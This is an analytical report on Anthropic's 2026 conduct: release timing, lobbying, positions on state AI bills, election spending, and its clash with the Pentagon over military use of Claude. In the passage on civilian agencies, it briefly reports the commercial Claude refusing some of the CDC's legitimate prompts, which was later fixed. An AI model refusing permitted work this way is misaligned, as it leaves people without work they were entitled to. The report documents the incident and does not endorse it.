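Any agreement would also need a way to measure progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A limit on training computation alone could therefore fail to slow much of the progress, though Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

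### Effects on release dates

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations (7th) | |
| June | Releases Fable 5 (9th), turns it off under US order (12th) | Receives US request to limit GPT-5.6 |
| July | Restores Fable 5 (1st) | |
| August | | Pauses frontier training |
| September | Releases Fable 5.1 (1st), calls for slower progress (12th) | Releases GPT-6 Astra (by the 11th), delays training again |
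| November | Releases Fable 5.2 (9th), announces delay in pretraining (30th) | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra (17th) |

The calls for a slowdown had no visible effect on flagship releases by early December. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 69 days after Fable 5.1, which had come 84 days after Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the September release much like any other software launch, as a combination of better performance, lower costs and new safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of pausing frontier training. The next model followed about ten weeks later, close to OpenAI's average interval for the year.

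Both companies might have released these models even sooner without the extra safety work, but only their internal schedules could confirm this. A pause in training also takes time to affect the public, because a developer can keep finishing and selling models that it has already trained. The restriction on Mythos Preview, which lasted nine weeks, was the only voluntary one that clearly kept a frontier model from the public in 2026.

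Anthropic's November delay will be easier to judge in the new year. One news report described a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well as in training. Anthropic has recently released a flagship every 69 to 84 days, and at that pace the successor to Fable 5.2 would arrive between mid-January and the start of February 2027. If Anthropic misses that window while OpenAI keeps to its usual pace, Anthropic will have made a sacrifice that customers and competitors can see.

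## Lobbying records and positions on bills

Any frontier developer has reasons to lobby, with or without a safety mission. American companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for. A company that reports lobbying on AI safety standards may want stricter standards or none at all.

The table's figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Anthropic's exact second-quarter figure, which comes from Quartz (2026).

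| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Total | Some subjects in the filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $13.1 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | $6.5 million | Children's safety online, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.6 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
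| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, privacy |

Anthropic spent about 60% more than OpenAI in these six months, though far less than Meta. OpenAI had spent more a year earlier, with $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to Anthropic's $360,000. Anthropic has also lobbied in a conventional way. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company started in 2023 with $210,000 and has since hired outside firms aligned with each of the main parties.

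Spending kept rising in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million of that, which leaves roughly $2.9 million for Nvidia. If Nvidia's spending then stayed flat, the two developers spent about $4.6 million in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The AI labs' interest in antitrust may reflect Amodei's request for an exemption that would let developers agree to slow down.

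Anthropic had urgent reasons of its own to spend more on lobbying. In the first quarter, it lobbied on procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter, the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's newest models offline, and the company's lobbyists met officials at Commerce, the Treasury and the White House. Any company in that position would have lobbied hard. OpenAI, which faced a government delay to one of its own models, also set a record for lobbying spending that quarter.

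### Positions on individual laws

The companies differ much more in what they ask for. The Future of Life Institute compared their positions in 2025, and the table adds others known by that September. *Public* means the company or one of its leaders stated the position openly, *trade groups* means an association the company belongs to stated it, and *reported* means it became known mainly through journalists or campaigners. A dash means no position was known, possibly only because the company kept quiet.

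| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (lobbying in 2022 and 2023) | – | Sought weaker duties (reported) | Sought weaker duties (reported) | Sought weaker duties (reported, partly public) |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable (public) | Opposed (public) | Opposed unless amended (public) | Lobbied against it (public) |
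| California's SB 53 (2025) | Supported (public) | Opposed (public) | – | "Step in [the right] direction", after it passed (public) |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Policy chief critical (public) | – | Opposed (trade groups) | Opposed (trade groups) |
| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed (public) | Supported (public) | Supported (public) | Supported (public) |

The comparison predates Illinois's enactment of SB 315 in 2026, so it has no positions on that law.

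Developers split most clearly over federal pre-emption, in which Congress would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put such a provision in a large budget bill. OpenAI and Google pushed for it, arguing that a mixture of state laws would create uncertainty and hold back innovation. Anthropic lobbied against it, and Amodei attacked the idea in the New York Times. The Senate dropped the provision that July. Anthropic does not object to national rules in principle, but it opposes removing state laws before adequate federal safeguards are in place.

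Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. A trade group lets a company oppose a popular bill without signing the letter, but it may also take a position that some of its members do not share. Its letter is therefore weaker evidence of a member's position than a letter from the company itself, such as Google's on SB 1047.

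Anthropic deserves little credit for its blank entry on the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta tried to limit the duties that the Act would place on general-purpose models. Anthropic was then a young company that had barely begun to lobby in its own country, and it may have had no lobbyists in Brussels. The companies' later choices are easier to compare. The three leading developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) signed the Act's code of practice, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

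Anthropic's position on the RAISE Act seemed closer to that of its rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads its policy work, criticised the bill in 2025. Some people who follow the companies' advocacy closely say Anthropic makes better recommendations than other developers but opposes almost any rule that goes beyond transparency. They also point out that Clark has often called regulation premature and warned about missing out on AI's benefits.

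### Anthropic and SB 1047

Anthropic's best-documented attempt to change a bill was over California's SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test models before release, submit to outside assessment and report incidents. An early version would also have let the state's attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred.

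Anthropic registered its position as "support if amended" and set out its objections in a July 2024 letter. It wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent, and wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding who was liable. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too new for officials to prescribe, and that the threat of liability would give companies a reason to find good ones.

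In August, legislators accepted much of what Anthropic had asked for. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices alone, but could still ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Legislators dropped the proposed new agency but kept a smaller board within an existing one. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and removed the threat of perjury charges over developers' safety statements. Other companies and researchers had also wanted changes, but the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic's involvement had softened key provisions.

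Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. The institute called this cautious support, while others classed Anthropic as neutral. The letter gave Newsom little reason to sign the bill, and he vetoed it that September. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has a far weaker safety record than Anthropic, endorsed the bill more plainly, writing that California "should probably pass" it.

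Critics charge that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to weaken the most serious AI bill of its time, California's SB 1047. The charge is strongest on enforcement, because the bill was meant to prevent catastrophes and the amendments removed much of the state's power to act before one happened. The change also suited Anthropic, since a company with a detailed safety plan makes more promises it could break and is therefore more exposed if the state can sue over the plan itself.

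Anthropic's defenders reply that the changes gave the bill a better chance of becoming law. The state Senate had already passed an earlier version by a wide margin, but the changes may have helped in the lower house, where an unamended bill might have failed. The legislature passed the amended version, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected to it, and the governor vetoed it.

Anthropic's conduct in 2024 fits a real preference for flexible rules, or an interest in avoiding lawsuits, better than a tactical compromise. It asked for a lighter bill than SB 1047 from the start, while a company that wanted strong regulation could have asked for the strong bill first and accepted a lighter one after it failed. Anthropic's defenders had a better argument in 2025, when SB 53, also by Wiener, became law with the company's support. SB 53 relied on disclosure and left out most of SB 1047's liability,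 so lighter bills evidently had a better chance in California.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Anthropic's largest political payments do not appear in its lobbying reports. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited the misuse of AI and the possibility of AI systems acting beyond their users' control. The group's priorities include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips and opposition to federal override of state laws without a strong national standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

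Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, bringing its total to $40 million, about 11 times what it had spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. The gifts equal less than 0.03% of the $141 billion the company has raised from investors.

Anthropic (2026) says Public First Action can use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. But the group has ties to three *super PACs*, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. If Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, other donors' money is free for campaigns, so the restriction matters less than it seems to. Most of the group's money, however, came from other donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total in June, before the second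 gift. That gift brought the total to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic had supplied at most 40%.

The main network on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the same amount. The Brockmans appear on published lists of its largest donors, but OpenAI does not. A president's personal gift is weaker evidence of a company's policy than a company donation, though OpenAI has publicly taken the same position as Leading the Future on overriding state laws. Amodei and some Anthropic researchers also gave their own money to Public First's super PACs. Meta set up separate super PACs in 2025, reportedly with tens of millions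 of dollars in each.

By 6 November, groups that favour regulation had spent more than the industry's groups. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, puts spending at $27.9 million for Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million for groups that want stricter rules. The larger figure includes organisations that are hostile to AI companies in general and are not allied with Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a second tracker, which found $79 million of AI spending across 68 seats. Either total contradicts an advocate's complaint, quoted by POGO in October, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. The complaint was more accurate about lobbying, where Meta and Google outspend Anthropic.

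The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

In the November general election, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it spent as much as $4.8 million. It finished with just over $20 million unspent. CNBC had earlier counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates it backed, but super PACs can easily raise their success rate by supporting favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry using this tactic, and Leading the Future also put most of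 its general election money into safe seats.

The Democrats backed by Public First's network won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost, so party probably mattered more than the network's money. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

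The winning candidates that Public First supported include Scott Wiener, who will now go to Congress. Anthropic helped to fund this network, though two years earlier it had asked for the bill Wiener wrote to be softened.

### Belief in regulation or commercial advantage

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), said more generally that companies benefit from regulation that hinders their competitors. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business doesn't need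 to capture rules it created.

The argument has a sound economic basis. Complying with a rule often costs small and large companies about the same amount, which is a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million compliance programme is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. A company that already does what the rule requires gains even more, because only its rivals have to pay for something new. Anthropic published the first safety framework, so a law that requires frameworks costs it very little.

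However, SB 53's framework rules apply to large frontier developers, so they do little direct harm to start-ups. They also cost Google and Meta too little to slow them down. Some advocates of regulation say SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too weak to make AI much safer. If they are right, the laws are probably also too weak to protect Anthropic from competition. Sacks's charge applies better to Anthropic's opposition to federal override, because it also protects state laws on other AI subjects, some of which may burden small companies.

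The commercial explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's conduct. SaferAI gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks almost equal scores, so a law requiring frameworks would have given the two companies about the same advantage. Yet OpenAI opposed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Google also had a framework and far more money for lawyers, but it joined OpenAI in favouring federal override. If such rules simply helped established companies, more of those companies should have wanted them.

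The companies' businesses may explain part of the difference. OpenAI has many more consumer users, so state laws on chatbots and children threaten it more, and it would gain more from a federal override of those laws. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and recruits people who worry about AI, and both groups may favor it for supporting regulation. These differences explain the companies' disagreement over federal override better than their disagreement over SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk.

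Positions that would cost Anthropic something help to separate the explanations.

| Anthropic's position | Possible cost to Anthropic | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 53 | Small, since it already published a framework | Rivals must do similar work |
| Opposed federal override | Differing state duties and a quarrel with the White House | Keeps laws that it already meets |
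| Supports export controls on chips | Friction with chip suppliers | Holds back Chinese rivals |
| Sought less enforcement before harm in SB 1047 | None | Fewer lawsuits |
| Says governments should be able to block unsafe releases | Delays to its own best models | Delays to rivals' models |

Anthropic's opposition to a federal override of state laws is good evidence, though not proof, that it acted out of belief. The administration that wanted the override was Anthropic's customer and regulator, and the other large developers supported it. A company interested only in revenue could have stayed silent and let the states defend their own laws. Anthropic gained some goodwill from the public and its own staff, but it also provoked a senior official who could make its dealings with the government harder.

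SB 1047 is evidence in the other direction, because Anthropic worked to remove a new legal risk that the bill's early version would have created for it. The company's criticism of the RAISE Act fits the same pattern. Up to 2025, Anthropic therefore seems to have sincerely wanted regulation, but not regulation that went much beyond the practices it had already adopted.

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more, including a government power to block unsafe releases. That power would most affect whichever company reached new capabilities first, which that year was often Anthropic. Anthropic endorsed it even after an order took Fable 5 offline, when a purely commercial company would have had strong reason to argue that officials could not be trusted with it. Anthropic attached conditions to its support and disputed that order, the only one officials had given. Its support will cost it significant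 revenue only if Congress creates the power and officials use it against a Claude model that Anthropic considers safe.

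## Military and state contracts

Anthropic's case for building frontier models does not require it to work for the military, but the company took up defence work early. After its break with the Pentagon, Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic had been "very lean forward" in this area (Fortune, 2026). Selling to armed forces therefore does not distinguish the developer with a safety mission from the others. Developers differ more in the terms they insist on, and in 2026 Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over two of its terms.

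### Entry into defence work

The large American developers dropped their objections to military work at nearly the same time.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Agrees with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies |
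| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joins the weapons maker Anduril to work on defences against drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Each receives a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |

Anthropic got a head start through Palantir, a data analysis software company that already had approval for classified work. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic's three rivals had joined the Pentagon's pilot programme by March 2026, but the military was not yet using their models on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had held back because it did not think its safeguards were ready. If that is true, OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic about classified work. However, OpenAI wrote this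 while defending a hurried deal, so it had reason to present its late arrival as prudence.

Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four winners of the July awards would compete for individual orders. The contracts stayed secret until a lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages, described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on what their next models might do, and take part in simulated crises. The shared wording mentions refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

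Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits the companies say they set. The term "autonomous systems" can cover unarmed machines, and Anthropic's usage policy still forbade lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic agreed to do the same work as xAI.

### Intelligence and civilian agencies

The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe Anthropic's government business. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in August 2025 the company agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government.

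Anthropic loosened its rules for military and state customers. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Anthropic had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses its models.

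Anthropic also accommodated civilian agencies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Government lawyers later cited the refusals as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The court found that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested the agency was unhappy with the result.

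### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass surveillance on principle. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

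His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not dependable enough to run them. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more dependable. Better models would therefore weaken Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, though they would strengthen its case against surveillance.

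On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

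Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security, and to cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other federal agency. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as essential in the second.

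Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either red line (Fortune, 2026). The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company and bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). He made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

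The government's best argument is that it should decide how the military uses technology, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that private companies were gaining power over decisions in war that belong to states. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier, so the argument more easily justifies switching suppliers than punishing Anthropic for refusing.

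### The lawsuits

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement statute, the Constitution and administrative law | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures (26 March) | Declined to suspend the designation (8 April) |
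| Main ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims (27 August) | For the government, by two votes to one (25 September) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no hidden access to models in military systems. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after announcing its ban and had told Anthropic that they were "very close". She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but held that it could not stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

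The appeals court in Washington decided a narrower question, and its majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that Claude posed a risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called this a victory for Trump. In an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same court had named Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as "the impetus" for the designation. That finding matters more than who wins when judging the company's mission, because it means that Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by signing.

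On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Krumins and Ligon (2026) listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the latest rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic was unlawful.

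### The cost of refusing

Anthropic's most certain loss is the July 2025 contract, worth at most $200 million over two years. That is about 0.14% of the $141 billion the company had raised by October 2026.

Anthropic also lost its lead in classified work. *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026) reported on 1 May that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI had signed contracts for classified systems. In September, the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out the week before. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so Anthropic would probably have lost some of this work anyway.

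The indirect losses are harder to add up. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that follows this advice may drop Claude even for work the ruling does not affect.

The courts disagreed about how serious the damage was. Lin found that the government's measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. In April the appeals court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). The company's fundraising suggests that the appeals court was closer to the actual outcome, though Lin was describing what could have happened if the whole ban had stood. The break was also incomplete,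 since by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified systems on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It named the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. The table compares the terms Anthropic wanted to keep with those OpenAI has published.

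| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that its policy permits | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Checks on use | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own safeguards in the cloud, and security-cleared staff |
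| Intelligence agencies | Permitted | Pentagon agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |

OpenAI's first version was weaker on surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for the use of data that anyone can buy. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the protection depended on what was technically legal, and that American governments had previously stretched that definition to cover sweeping surveillance. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording within days, although Axios reported then that they had not formally signed it. The new wording extended the restriction to commercially acquired data, which SiliconANGLE (2026) counted among the most important changes. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original wording had left "legitimate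 questions unanswered".

Suppose the Pentagon buys the location records of a million Americans and asks a model to work out who attended a protest. Anthropic's terms would forbid this, but OpenAI's original terms arguably would not, because the records were for sale. OpenAI's revised terms forbid deliberate tracking with purchased data, so they should cover this case. A government lawyer could still argue that the tracking was incidental to some other purpose, or that "consistent with applicable laws" permits any lawful use. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's changing explanations that week raised further doubts about the company's willingness to resist the government.

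A larger difference remains on weapons. OpenAI's clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the Pentagon directive it cites calls for rigorous testing but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, but this does not add a ban. Its stronger protection is technical, since it supplies its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This probably rules out a drone that runs on ChatGPT, but whether it rules out a remote system that picks targets and passes them to other machines is less clear.

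OpenAI also criticised other developers for reducing their models' safeguards and relying on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this criticism. Anthropic's terms forbade more, so its approach offers more protection against uses that are legal but harmful. OpenAI had a better chance of noticing a violation under its terms, which offers more protection against a customer that breaks them, provided that OpenAI's safeguards work as it describes.

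Outsiders cannot confirm that AI developers uphold their safety missions in military contracts. The government redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that another document contained a promise of models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the wording. If that is true, OpenAI refused a Pentagon demand, and the public would not have known without a lawsuit.

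Much less is known about Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order implies that both accepted "any lawful use", and the papers The Intercept obtained show no oversight section for either. However, the government had not yet released their contracts for classified systems, and those contracts may contain limits outsiders have not seen.

### Reported use in Venezuela and Iran

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials took an inquiry from Anthropic about its technology as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic disputed this, according to Scientific American, which also quoted an official's threat to make the company "pay a price". Amodei has since said that Anthropic never objected to any particular operation.

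The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Two people familiar with the technology told the New York Times that the military was using Anthropic's models in the war. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used them in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military had confirmed using AI and said that humans made the final decisions. Claude's use in the campaign is well reported, but accounts of its exact role rely largely on anonymous sources. The Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Claude, so the military could keep using it during the war without breaking its own order.

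On the first day, an American airstrike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 120 children, by The Intercept's count. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in choosing that target. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know.

Amodei has responded to criticism of such operations by saying that they did not cross Anthropic's red lines. He is right about the wording, because he defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates with no human involvement. A model may therefore suggest targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves them quickly and the target turns out to be a school. The red lines allowed the kind of warfare the Pentagon was already conducting and prohibited a kind that it may not yet have wanted from Claude.

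Amodei's ignorance about Minab is also a problem for the red lines, because a company that cannot find out whether its model helped select a particular target could not find out whether the military had crossed a red line either. Anthropic therefore had no means of enforcing the two promises it gave up its contract to keep.

### Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China and other countries it does not serve. OpenAI and Google also kept their services out of China, but Anthropic's rule depended on ownership as well as location, so it covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

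Amodei puts the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. If the company's own figure is roughly right, the rule cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon contract could have brought in. The rule has attracted far less attention, perhaps because no official attacked Anthropic over it.

The rule fits the company's stated fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI, though it still accepted investment from foreign states. The rule also made it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, and it pleased officials in Washington when Anthropic was seeking defence work. A developer with no safety mission could have adopted the rule for these commercial and political reasons alone, although Anthropic's main rivals had not gone as far.

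### The refusal as evidence of a mission

Anthropic knew the risk when it refused, because Hegseth had threatened two days earlier to cut it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Nvidia for computing power, and all three hold defence contracts, so full enforcement might have left it unable to train or sell its models. It may have expected the courts to prevent that, but it could not be sure. A company that used safety only for appearances could easily have signed and announced, as OpenAI did, that the contract protected its red lines.

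The refusal also brought benefits, though nobody can say how large they might be. The backlash against OpenAI shows that many people cared about the issue, and some of them were presumably potential customers or recruits. Anthropic employs people who joined because of its values and could easily find work elsewhere, so signing might have driven away researchers worth more to the company than a $100 million-a-year contract. But in February these benefits were speculative, while the threats were specific. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic's values can override its commercial interests than any framework or system card, for which it gave up much less.

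Those values may be separate from the safety mission. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", but its objection to surveillance is about civil liberties, and a company that did not fear AI catastrophe could share it. Google, which had no safety brand, took a similar position in 2018. After staff protests, it declined to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It kept that pledge for nearly seven years. The Maven system later ran on Claude, until the Pentagon moved that work to other models in 2026.

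The comparison with Google suggests that determined employees can push a company without a safety mission into a costly refusal, and that the refusal may not last. Anthropic also looks less unusual beside Google than beside its rivals in 2026. However, Anthropic held out under a direct government threat, which Google did not face in 2018.

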